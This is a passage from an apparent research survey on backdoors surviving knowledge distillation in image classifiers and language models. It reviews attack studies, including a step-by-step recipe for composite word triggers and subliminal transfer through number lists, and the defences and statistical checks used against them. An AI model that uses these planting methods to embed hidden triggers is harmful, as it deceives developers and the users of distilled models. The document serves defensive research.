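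Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the concentration of images satisfying the frequency rule in certain classes. The coarse layout that triggers the backdoor also helps the model recognize those classes, so a repair that weakens the backdoor also weakens that recognition. They list neural attention distillation, the repair that stopped Wang and Zhao's backdoor, among their defenses but give no results for it.

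### Counting the teacher's answers

If clean images trigger a backdoor, its effect must appear in the teacher's outputs on those images. In a balanced set of 10,000 clean transfer images, each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes should be the teacher's top answer about 10 times. If 3% to 5% of the images satisfy a DAR rule and the teacher follows it, the target class will be the top answer roughly 300 to 500 times. The defender already records the teacher's outputs for distillation, so they can count these answers without extra queries or labels.

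No one has published a test of this check on DAR. The prediction is inferred from the poisoning rates, but the accuracy figures fit it well. If the backdoor sends 5% of images to the wrong class, a ResNet50 should lose about 3.8 of its 76.7 points of accuracy, and the spatial DAR teacher lost 3.6. The expected loss for the 3% rule is 2.3 points, and the frequency DAR teacher lost 2.1.

The same estimate is possible for other attacks. Wang and Zhao report how often a teacher assigns triggered images to the target class and how much higher that rate is than the rate for clean images. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the rate for clean images.

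| Teacher | Expected share of target class (%) | Estimated share on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, spatial DAR, ImageNet | 0.1 | 5 |
| Lee and colleagues, frequency DAR, ImageNet | 0.1 | 3 |
| Ge and colleagues (re-implemented), ImageNet-50 | 2 | 73 |
| Wang and Zhao, ImageNet-50 | 2 | 5 |
| Wang and Zhao, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 |
| Liu and colleagues, labels changed, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 |

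With ten classes the check is nearly useless, because a clean classifier can easily favor one class by a point. Many classes make an excess easier to see, but several things could still hide it:

- The attacker can relabel fewer images. A ResNet18 teacher with a 1% frequency rule had an ASR of 99.68% and no loss of accuracy. Its target class should still come up about ten times too often, but an even rarer rule would be less visible. Lee and colleagues found that the ASR can drop at low rates, which limits how far an attacker can go.
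- Several rules with different target classes would spread the excess.
- The transfer data may be unbalanced, or consist of foreign images that any teacher would sort into a few classes. Counting the answers of a trusted model on the same images gives a fairer baseline than 0.1%, if the defender has one.
- Images of a different kind may rarely satisfy the rule. When Lee and colleagues measured this on artificially degraded ImageNet pictures, 32% of the foggy ones satisfied the frequency rule but only 0.2% of the snowy ones.

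Clean images assigned to the target class are best counted on the teacher, before distillation. The frequency DAR student was only 0.4 points less accurate than a clean teacher's student, which suggests that it assigns fewer clean images to the target class than its teacher does. The trigger still works on the student 96.65% of the time.

A suspicious count doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since bad labels or a flawed dataset could cause the same excess. Looking at the images the teacher assigns to the class should help, because under a DAR rule most of them would plainly show something else.

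### Owners who want the trigger to survive

Some model owners use backdoors as watermarks. The owner trains the model to give particular wrong answers to secret inputs. If a competitor later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner tries those inputs on it, and the same wrong answers suggest a copy. A competitor who can only query the original would copy it by distillation, usually on ordinary inputs. An ordinary watermark would then disappear, just as the conventional backdoors did. Lee and colleagues present persistence under distillation partly as a requirement for proving ownership this way.

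*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) describes one way to make a watermark survive copying. According to the paper, a network can learn the watermark and the task in separate parts, so copying the task leaves the watermark behind. The owner therefore adds a term to the training loss, the soft nearest neighbor loss, which compares how close an input's features are to those of its own group with how close they are to features in general. When the term is small, watermarked and ordinary inputs form separate clusters. Increasing it during training makes the clusters overlap, so the same neurons have to handle both, and anyone who copies the task also copies the watermark. Wang and Zhao's slow fine-tuning also ties the trigger to the clean task, but as an attack rather than a defense.

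A watermark that shows up in any model is worse than none, because it would lead the owner to accuse competitors who copied nothing. The owner therefore has to show that independently trained models do not give the secret answers. Many of the attack experiments leave out this control.

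## Distilling a suspect language model

Most of the students described so far were image classifiers, and many started from random weights. Few developers can afford to train a language model from random weights, so a defender usually fine-tunes a trusted pretrained model on the suspect teacher's outputs. This student still counts as fresh, but it can already refuse requests, write French or give harmful advice, so it only has to learn when to do these things to acquire a backdoor.

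The defender collects the teacher's answers to a set of prompts, often a public instruction dataset. The student then learns from either the text of those answers (sequence distillation) or the teacher's token probabilities (logit distillation). Anyone who downloads the teacher can compute both, but a user who accesses it through a company's API may receive only text. The choice between soft and hard labels made little difference for image classifiers on in-distribution data, but for language models, the choice between probabilities and text can determine whether the backdoor carries over.

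### Rare triggers and composite triggers

De Muri and colleagues used six backdoored versions of the openly available Llama 2 as teachers. Each teacher was meant to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained its trigger. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B by matching the teacher's logits on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 general instructions. They then counted how many of 300 harmful requests each model answered.

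| Trigger | Teacher ASR (%) | Student ASR (%) | Student without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All three of those together | 36.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| "SUDO" | 93.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

No student exceeded 5.7%, and the trigger raised the rate by at most three percentage points. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The "SUDO" teacher is the better test, and its student answered almost no harmful requests. De Muri and colleagues found the trigger words in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none.

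They then built a trigger that ordinary prompts contain in pieces. The attacker does the following:

1. Guess which dataset the defender will use, and pick three words that are common in it but rarely occur together. For Alpaca, these were "following", "given" and "sentence". Each occurs in roughly 3,800 to 5,400 instructions, but only 128 instructions contain all three.
2. Insert the three words at random positions in some training prompts, and pair those prompts with the behavior the attacker wants.
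3. Add ordinary prompts with normal answers, leaving out every prompt that contains any of the three words.
4. Fine-tune the teacher on the mixture.

Because of the third step, the teacher never trains on "given" alongside a normal answer, so a prompt with only that word slightly raises the probability of the attacker's behavior, usually without changing what the teacher writes. The student learns the small increase from each of the three words, and together these increases can change its answer. As with the natural image patterns that Lee, Kim and colleagues used, the clean transfer data itself supports the rule.

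To test this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed all Alpaca instructions that contained a trigger word, then put them back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more of these instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, so the 128 that contain the whole trigger were not the main cause.

When one Llama 2 model was distilled into another, the same setup used for the six older backdoors, the composite trigger reached an ASR of 25.3%, against 5.1% without the trigger. Other pairs of models gave higher figures, but some are misleading. A Qwen2.5 student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger but also 45.3% without it, so distillation had mostly damaged its refusals in general.

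### When the attacker guesses the wrong dataset

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. One teacher learned to comply with harmful requests when triggered, and another learned to answer in French. In the table, the attacker chose the words for the Alpaca dataset, but the defender may have distilled on a different one. The second column counts every occurrence of the three words, so a prompt with two of them counts twice.

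| Transfer data | Trigger words per 100 prompts | French answers, without / with trigger (%) | Harmful answers, without / with trigger (%) | Harmful answers, student of a clean teacher, no trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 27 | 1.9 / 62.8 | 1.9 / 23.9 | 10.0 |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 33 | 1.9 / 50.2 | 2.3 / 8.9 | 9.0 |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 11 | 3.5 / 13.4 | 2.2 / 7.8 | 9.0 |
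| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 9 | 0.2 / 10.6 | 15.8 / 24.0 | 20.0 |

The French backdoor carried over to all four students. It was strong on the two datasets where the trigger words are common and weak on the two where they are rarer. For comparison, students of a clean teacher never answered in French.

The results for harmful answers are harder to interpret. On CodeAlpaca and ShareGPT, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from about 2% to between 8% and 9%, which is no higher than the rate for a clean teacher's student without any trigger. The backdoored teacher's training included refusals of harmful requests, which probably made its students more cautious. De Muri and colleagues don't report how a clean teacher's student responds to the three trigger words, so they can't rule out that the words alone weaken refusals a little.

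An attacker can also choose trigger words for several datasets at once. With words chosen for Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca together, the ASR for harmful answers was 59.9% on ShareGPT and 36.9% on CodeAlpaca. On Alpaca it fell from 23.9% to 16.9%, because the attacker had to divide the poisoned examples among more words.

Lowering the student's learning rate is not a dependable remedy. Reducing it to a quarter of its usual value cut the French backdoor from 64.0% to 28.1% with almost no change in benchmark scores. But for harmful answers, the same reduction produced a student that complied 31.6% of the time without any trigger.

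### The teacher's text or its token probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues compared distillation from text with distillation from probabilities, using the same 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of instructions and questions. Their teachers, a Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma-4B, learned to refuse any request containing a trigger. The triggers were a combination of the words "name", "difference" and "many", the rare word "BadMagic", and two arbitrary numbers. Every teacher refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

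They distilled each teacher into two students, one that started from the same pretrained model as the teacher and one that was smaller. They also repeated everything using 3,000 lists of numbers written by the teacher instead of its answers to Dolly prompts. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each student refused, as judged by another language model.

| Student | Trigger | Before distillation | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities |
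|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Composite | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| | BadMagic | 0.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| | 86465 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| | 19152 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Composite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| | BadMagic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| | 86465 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| | 19152 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
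| Gemma-4B | Composite | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| | BadMagic | 4.0 | 2.5 | 41.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| | 86465 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 44.0 | 5.5 | 35.0 |
| | 19152 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Composite | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| | BadMagic | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| | 86465 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| | 19152 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

With the composite trigger on Dolly, students refused 0% to 3% of triggered prompts after training on text and 19% to 85.5% after training on probabilities. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the training signal.

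The teacher's probabilities give the student much more information than its sampled text does. For example, suppose 300 of the 3,000 prompts contain one trigger word, and on those prompts the teacher gives a 2% chance to the opening of a refusal, where a clean model would give 0.1%. The teacher's text would contain about six refusals among the 300 answers, too few for the student to connect them with the word. In logit distillation, the student is trained on the 2% probability for all 300 prompts.

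Text sampled from the teacher gives the student a noisy version of the signal in the teacher's probabilities. For a single next token at a temperature of 1, the gradient of the KL loss with respect to the student's logit for token $k$ is $q_k - p_k$, where $q$ is the student's probability and $p$ the teacher's. When the student trains on a sampled token $y$, the gradient is $q_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$. The teacher samples token $k$ with probability $p_k$, so the two gradients are equal on average. More text should therefore make up for some of the missing detail. A result from 3,000 prompts doesn't show that training on text stays safe with millions.

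Mansurov et al. describe De Muri et al.'s method as sequence distillation, but De Muri et al. write that their students matched the teacher's logits. If so, the two studies agree that composite triggers can transfer through the teacher's output probabilities, and neither shows one transferring through text alone.

Results for rare triggers differ. After training on Dolly probabilities, the students of Mansurov and colleagues refused 6.5% to 46% of prompts with the rare word or a number, while the rare triggers De Muri and colleagues tested barely transferred. The difference may come from the target behavior, because a student that has become slightly more likely to refuse may do so whenever an out-of-place word makes a prompt look odd. The Qwen3-1.7B students gave the inserted trigger as their reason in 14 of 60 refusals, for example by objecting that "BadMagic" is not valid in a database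 query. With the composite trigger, students often replied that they didn't understand the question.

Mansurov and colleagues did not insert other strange words to check whether the students had learned a backdoor or were refusing odd prompts in general. They also don't report refusal rates for students of a clean teacher. The untrained students rarely refused, so distillation did cause the change, but it is unknown how closely the change depends on the exact trigger. Most of the figures also come from a single training run.

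Searching the students' outputs for the teachers' exact wording would have missed the backdoor. The teachers repeated one fixed refusal sentence, and no student reproduced it, not even the one that refused 85.5% of the time.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In the number experiments, the students trained on data unrelated to refusals or instructions, yet some of the backdoor still passed to them through the teacher's probabilities. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had found a related effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, as recounted in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

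A preference for owls applies all the time, whereas a backdoor requires the student to learn a condition too. To test whether that can happen, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-9B model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. It did so on 95.5% of prompts with female names and never on others. They then used it as a teacher in three steps:

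1. The teacher continued 200,000 lists of numbers, which contained no names and no French.
2. The researchers discarded answers that the original model would also have given, and kept the half of the remainder that was most typical of the teacher. About 90,000 lists were left.
3. A new copy of the original Qwen3.5-9B learned to match the teacher's probabilities over the 29 tokens that can occur in such a list. It received no information about how likely the teacher was to produce a French word.

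The three students, each with its own teacher, answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names, and on none of the prompts with male names or no names. Female names that the teacher had never trained on triggered French almost as often.

The backdoor also passed through text alone, but Dubiński and colleagues used 4.5 million lists to train that student. It answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with female names at one point in training and on 8.5% at the end. This fits the idea that text is a noisier form of the probabilities. The 50-fold difference in data is only a rough guide, however, because the text came from a different kind of teacher, one altered by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

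Two features of the experiment made transfer easier than it would be for a real defender. First, the researchers kept the lists most typical of the teacher, which a defender would have no reason to do with a suspect model. Second, they fine-tuned both models with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and applied it only to the attention layers, which they note is not standard practice. When they applied it to all layers at the same size, the student answered in French at most 1.0% of the time.

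Subliminal learning is therefore a weaker route than a composite trigger. It still matters because a defender who reads the transfer data will find nothing to remove, and replacing natural prompts with numbers or other neutral material does not guarantee a clean student.

### The dispute over shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed only between models that came from the same pretrained model. They also gave a theoretical reason, which a simplified version makes clear. Let a teacher and a student both start at weights $\theta_0$, and let fine-tuning move the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs on an input $x$ then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and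 the teacher's, its weights move by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change on any input, and it moves toward that change whenever the teacher's outputs on $x$ differ from the original model's. Fine-tuning that planted a backdoor is part of $\Delta$, so the student may take on some of that change even when trained on lists of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the same correction to its outputs may not move it in the teacher's direction.

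The argument covers small changes and doesn't determine which behaviors transfer. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit in practice when they tried to transfer the ability to count letters. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy after training on a Qwen teacher's text, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher hadn't been trained to count.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that shared starting weights are necessary. They gave small Pythia language models a preference for an animal and had them write number sequences. They then trained other Pythia models on the numbers, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference, and counted how many of the other students gave the animal a higher probability than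 every control did.

| Teacher and student have | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| The same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither in common | 19 | 0.8 |

Even the last two rows are far above chance, so the effect does not require shared starting weights. It is much smaller without them, which may be why Cloud and colleagues didn't detect it.

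Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs from the same model when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. The animal preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But here the student trained on ordinary text, and the teacher's probabilities may have shown it that the animal's name was more likely. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed when teacher and student came from the same model.

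The two sides therefore partly measure different things. When a trait shows directly in the teacher's probabilities for related words, the student's starting weights matter little. If the student only has signals unrelated to the trait, transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a pretrained model. Tang and colleagues tested preferences, not backdoors, and there appears to be no published test of whether number sequences can carry a backdoor between different pretrained models.

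Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher should weaken this hidden route with little downside for the defender. It won't stop a composite trigger, because the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts already contain the signal. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, a French backdoor passed from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student with an attack success rate of 68.6%.

### Triggered prompts in the transfer data

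Prompts scraped from the web, like scraped images, may contain the whole trigger, in which case the teacher gives the attacker's answer in plain text. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inherited or Learned?* with teachers that refuse requests containing the string "tq". They used 3,000 Dolly prompts to distill teachers with three to four billion weights into students from the same family with one billion or fewer. They inserted the string into 150 of those prompts, either at a random place or at the end.

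They also tested every model with six other two-letter strings, such as "zx". Selectivity is the refusal rate for "tq" minus the average rate for the other strings. A model that refuses prompts with any unusual string scores about zero, however often it refuses. To find out what the teacher contributed, they trained more students without a teacher on the same prompts, using the refusal as the answer to triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest.

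| Model family and trigger position | Teacher's selectivity (points) | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, random | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, end | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2, random | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2, end | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma 3, random | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3, end | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. The 150 examples were enough, so a clean teacher would not have protected a student if the attacker also controlled the student's answers to those prompts. The Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion weights, needed the teacher. The students that learned a trigger at random positions also needed it, probably because that trigger appears in a different context each time.

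The Qwen teacher whose trigger came at the end of the prompt refused 99.5% of prompts with "tq" and 99.0% of prompts with other strings, so it had learned to refuse almost any unfamiliar ending. This lends some support to the doubt about the rare triggers that Mansurov and colleagues tested, because a student can refuse triggered prompts often without having learned the particular trigger.

Where in a prompt a student's trigger worked depended on the transfer data, not the teacher. Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end of prompts also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% of prompts with it at the end.

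Removing all the triggered prompts kept selectivity within 0.4 points of zero for every model family and trigger position. Sumit and colleagues also varied the number of triggered prompts for the Qwen students with the trigger at the end. The backdoor transferred with 150 triggered prompts but not with 60. They kept the total at 3,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of triggered prompts matters. If the number matters, a much larger dataset could pass on the backdoor with a far smaller share.

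In these experiments, the teacher's text alone passed on much of the backdoor. Qwen students trained only on this text, without the teacher's probabilities, reached a selectivity of 39.8 points. Sequence distillation looked safe to Mansurov and colleagues because their prompts did not contain the full trigger and so did not elicit the refusal from the teacher.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

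In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. The student $S$ answers a prompt $x$ with a sequence of tokens $y$. At each position $k$, the teacher $T$ computes probabilities for the next token given the prompt and what the student has written so far, and the student trains to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(S(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<k})\,\|\,T(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

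The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, so the loss is largest where the student puts high probability on tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Developers like the method because it trains the student on the kind of text it will produce in use. A defender might also hope that it is safer, since the teacher generates no text.

*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its teachers gave harmful answers when a prompt contained an uncommon word that fitted its sentence, such as "procure" in place of "order". With triggers in 0.5% of the transfer prompts, the students' attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the pair of models.

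The study compared on-policy distillation with three methods that train on fixed answers from the teacher. The teacher and student were both Llama-3.2-3B, and 2% of the prompts contained the trigger.

| Method | ASR (%) | Harmful answers without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Teacher's text | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Teacher's probabilities, ordinary KL divergence | 61.7 | 8.3 |
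| Teacher's probabilities, KL divergence in the on-policy direction | 53.3 | 16.7 |

The last method uses the same divergence as on-policy distillation but gave the lowest ASR, so training on the student's own answers must account for much of the difference. The results of the three methods with fixed answers are too close to rank, given the variation between runs.

Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer that the student wrote during training, but the ASR still rose with the share of triggered prompts. Even on a harmless answer, the teacher's probabilities show how much more likely it would have been to write something harmful. When the researchers averaged the teacher's probabilities for each triggered prompt and its clean counterpart and trained the student on the average, it responded to triggered and clean prompts in nearly the same way.

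Their defense tries to do something similar without knowing the trigger:

1. Find the uncommon words in a prompt and replace them with synonyms, checking that the meaning stays the same.
2. Let the student answer the original prompt.
3. At each position in the answer, compute the teacher's probabilities for the original prompt and for the rewritten one.
4. Where the two differ by more than a small threshold, train the student on the probabilities for the rewritten prompt.

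In the table's setting, this cut the ASR from 89.2% to 15.0% and the rate of harmful answers without the trigger from 15.8% to 5.0%. ONION, an older defense that deletes words that seem out of place, left the ASR at 30.8%, and fine-tuning on clean data left it at 55.0%.

The defense suits the uncommon words that Fu and colleagues chose as triggers. It leaves common words like "following", "given" and "sentence" alone, so a composite trigger made of such words would probably pass through unchanged.

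## Checking whether the student is clean

A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure the student's ASR directly but still has to interpret it. A defender, who doesn't know the trigger, has to look for indirect signs.

### Reference students

A student may respond to a trigger because its teacher passed on a backdoor, because someone tampered with the transfer data, or because the trigger fools almost any model. The attack success rate (ASR) alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers can do so by comparing the student with reference students, which have the same architecture, starting weights and training settings but differ in one respect.

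The most useful comparison is with a student distilled from a clean teacher on the same transfer data. If that student also responds to the trigger, the cause may be the transfer data, as in Ma's attack, or the trigger itself. Distilling the clean teacher again on data from a trusted source distinguishes between these two causes.

| Student of the suspect teacher | Student of a clean teacher, same data | Student of a clean teacher, trusted data | Likely source of the response |
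|---|---|---|---|
| High ASR | Low | Low | The teacher |
| High ASR | High | Low | The transfer data |
| High ASR | High | High | The trigger, which works on any model |

A student of a clean teacher is a useful control only if the researcher tests the trigger on it. Chen, Li and colleagues, who built teachers with a dormant backdoor, report student ASRs of up to 99.94% and an ASR of 0 for every student of a clean teacher. They probably never tested the trigger on those clean students. Some were only about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, and with evenly spread errors, such a student would assign about 1.5% of the images from other classes to the target class, so a true zero is very unlikely. The researchers had also optimized their trigger to fool a clean teacher and its student. When Wang and Zhao built a similar trigger, it raised the share of images that a clean teacher assigned to the target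 class by up to 89.8 percentage points.

It also helps to compare the student with one trained on the same inputs without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues used this control to show that some language models learn a backdoor from triggered prompts alone. But the control can mislead when its training answers are harder to fit than the teacher's text. Their no-teacher students trained on human-written answers to the clean prompts and had an average training loss of 1.9 to 2.1, against 0.6 to 1.0 for the teacher's text. A student that struggles with the clean answers may have less capacity for the few poisoned ones, so part of the gap between the two students may be unrelated to the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

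They also tried six other strings in place of the trigger. Qwen students whose trigger appeared at random positions refused 16.1% of triggered prompts, but this is little evidence of a backdoor because they also refused 18.6% of prompts with a different string and 12.0% of unaltered ones. Gemma students in the same setting refused 79.2% of triggered prompts and 25.5% of those with other strings. Their teachers refused 99.9% and 14.1%, so this backdoor transferred but became less specific to the trigger.

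Fu and colleagues kept the teacher and the prompts the same and changed only the teacher's signal, either removing its response to the trigger or misdirecting it. They conclude that a backdoor forms only if the trigger shifts the teacher's probabilities in a consistent direction.

### What chance alone produces

If a student's errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the share of other classes' images that it assigns to the target class is

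$$\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

where $a$ is its clean accuracy and $K$ is the number of classes. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the student with the 8×8 Trojan square had an accuracy of 72.6% and an ASR of 17.8%. Chance would give 27.4% divided by 9, or about 3%, so the measured rate is nearly six times higher. For an ImageNet student with 71% accuracy, chance is 29% divided by 999, or about 0.03%.

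Classifiers confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, so their errors are not spread evenly across classes. A better baseline is the share of clean images from other classes that the same student assigns to the target class. This baseline still leaves out errors the trigger causes by covering part of the image, which can be measured only with a reference student.

The test must also exclude triggered images from the target class. A model without a backdoor classifies most of them correctly, and each correct answer would count as a successful attack. If the student with 72.6% accuracy had no backdoor and the trigger had no effect, it would assign 3% of the images from the other nine classes and 72.6% of those from the target class to the target. On a balanced test set, that gives an ASR of 10%. In a two-class task, including the target-class images would give a harmless model an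 ASR of 50%.

### How many triggered inputs to test

A student may respond to so few triggered inputs that a small test finds none. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no hits in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 triggered inputs activates the backdoor, the true activation rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 triggered inputs with no activations.

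Small tests also make differences hard to interpret. Among the six older triggers that De Muri and colleagues tested, the largest increase was from 6 to 15 answers on 300 harmful requests (2% to 5%). If the trigger had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 20, and in at least one of six comparisons about a quarter of the time, so the result fits a very weak backdoor and no backdoor about equally well.

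Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information than answers to new prompts. Sumit and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 120 instructions, or 960 per trigger. If none showed the backdoor, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the backdoor rate. But if the response depends mainly on the instruction, there are effectively only 120 independent tests, and the limit is 2.5%. The researchers therefore kept all versions of an instruction together when computing uncertainty intervals.

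### Searching the student for a trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run Neural Cleanse on the student. For each class, Neural Cleanse uses gradient steps to find the smallest single pattern that makes the student assign most clean images from the other classes to that class.

Neural Cleanse measures a pattern's size $s_k$ by adding up its pixel changes. With $m$ as the median size over all classes, the anomaly index of class $k$ is

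$$\frac{m-s_k}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-m|}$$

An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a student's ten classes need patterns of size 15, 50, 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 65, 66 and 70. The median is 60.5 and the median distance from it is 5, so the class with size 15 has an index of 6.1 and the class with size 50 has an index of 1.4. The threshold also produces false alarms. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, a clean class would exceed it 2.3% of the time, and about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one class above it.

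Chen, Li and colleagues advise developers to test every distilled student, but they ran all their detectors on teachers. Neural Cleanse gave the true target class an index of 0 in all three teachers and flagged two classes that were not the target in one of them, with indices of 2.01 and 2.10. BTI-DBF, a newer search method, picked the wrong class for two teachers and found nothing in the third. BAN, another recent method, picked a wrong class in all five trials. These detectors might have worked on the students, whose backdoors are active, but there appears to be no published measurement of how well they work on distilled students.

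The same researchers tested one defense on the students, SampDetox, which processes each input before the model classifies it. It lowered one student's ASR from 99.94% to 56.42%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.62% to 84.13%. Repairing the teacher with neural attention distillation lowered its ASR to 9.60%, but a student then distilled from it still had an ASR of 99.94%.

The closest available measurement of trigger search on students comes from Hong and colleagues' repair step. Used alone, it did little to remove the BadNets grid backdoor because its search mostly found other patterns. Searching one class at a time should help, since a stronger pattern for another class then can't hide the target class's trigger.

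The defender must also decide how large a pattern to allow in the search. Wang and Zhao optimized patterns to fool models without backdoors and measured how much the patterns increased a clean CIFAR-10 teacher's target-class predictions. The increase was 14 points when each pixel value could change by 8/255 of its range, 70 points at 16/255, and 88 points at 24/255. A defender who allows changes of 16/255 will therefore probably find a pattern that works in any student, even a clean one. Running the same search on a reference student shows what pattern size is normal.

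In principle, a limit of 8/255 could separate the two cases, because Wang and Zhao's own trigger stays within that limit and hardly affects students of clean teachers. A search that adds up pixel changes, as Neural Cleanse does, might miss that trigger. Changing all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds up to about 96, while a 3×3 patch changes 27 values and adds up to at most 27. The faint pattern is harder to see than the patch, but its total is more than three times as large, so a defender should also run a search that limits the largest change to any pixel.

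Another option is to check individual inputs with SCALE-UP, which increases an input's pixel values and flags the input if the model's prediction stays stable. Wang and Zhao tested it on their backdoored teachers but not on students. The teachers' confidence fell in nearly the same way on triggered and clean images, so SCALE-UP could not tell the two apart.

### Watching where teacher and student disagree

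Once the student is in use, the defender can run its inputs, or a sample of them, through the teacher too and inspect the disagreements. What this reveals depends on which model responds to the trigger:

- If only the teacher responds, the disagreements include triggered inputs that the teacher assigns to the target class. Once the defender identifies some, they have examples of the trigger and can measure the student's ASR.
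- If only the student responds, as with the dormant backdoors of Chen, Li and colleagues, nearly every triggered input produces a disagreement. Testing the teacher would have found nothing.
- If both respond, they agree on the attacker's answer and the comparison misses the backdoor. Catching it requires a third model that never learned from the suspect teacher.

Ordinary mistakes make rare triggers hard to notice. Suppose teacher and student disagree on 8% of 10,000 ordinary inputs, and the student's answers in those 800 cases are spread evenly over ten classes, about 80 each. If an attacker adds 100 triggered inputs that only the student responds to, the target class rises to about 180, which stands out. With 10 triggered inputs it rises to about 90, which is within normal variation. Counting disagreements by class can therefore reveal frequent use of a trigger, but a single triggered input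 would go unnoticed unless someone happened to inspect it. There seem to be no published tests of this kind of monitoring on distilled students.

Language models rarely produce identical text, so the defender has to compare behavior, such as whether each model refused the request. The defender can also replace a suspicious word in a prompt with several unrelated words, as Sumit and colleagues did, to see whether the student's behavior depends on that specific word.

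### Other seeds and other transfer data

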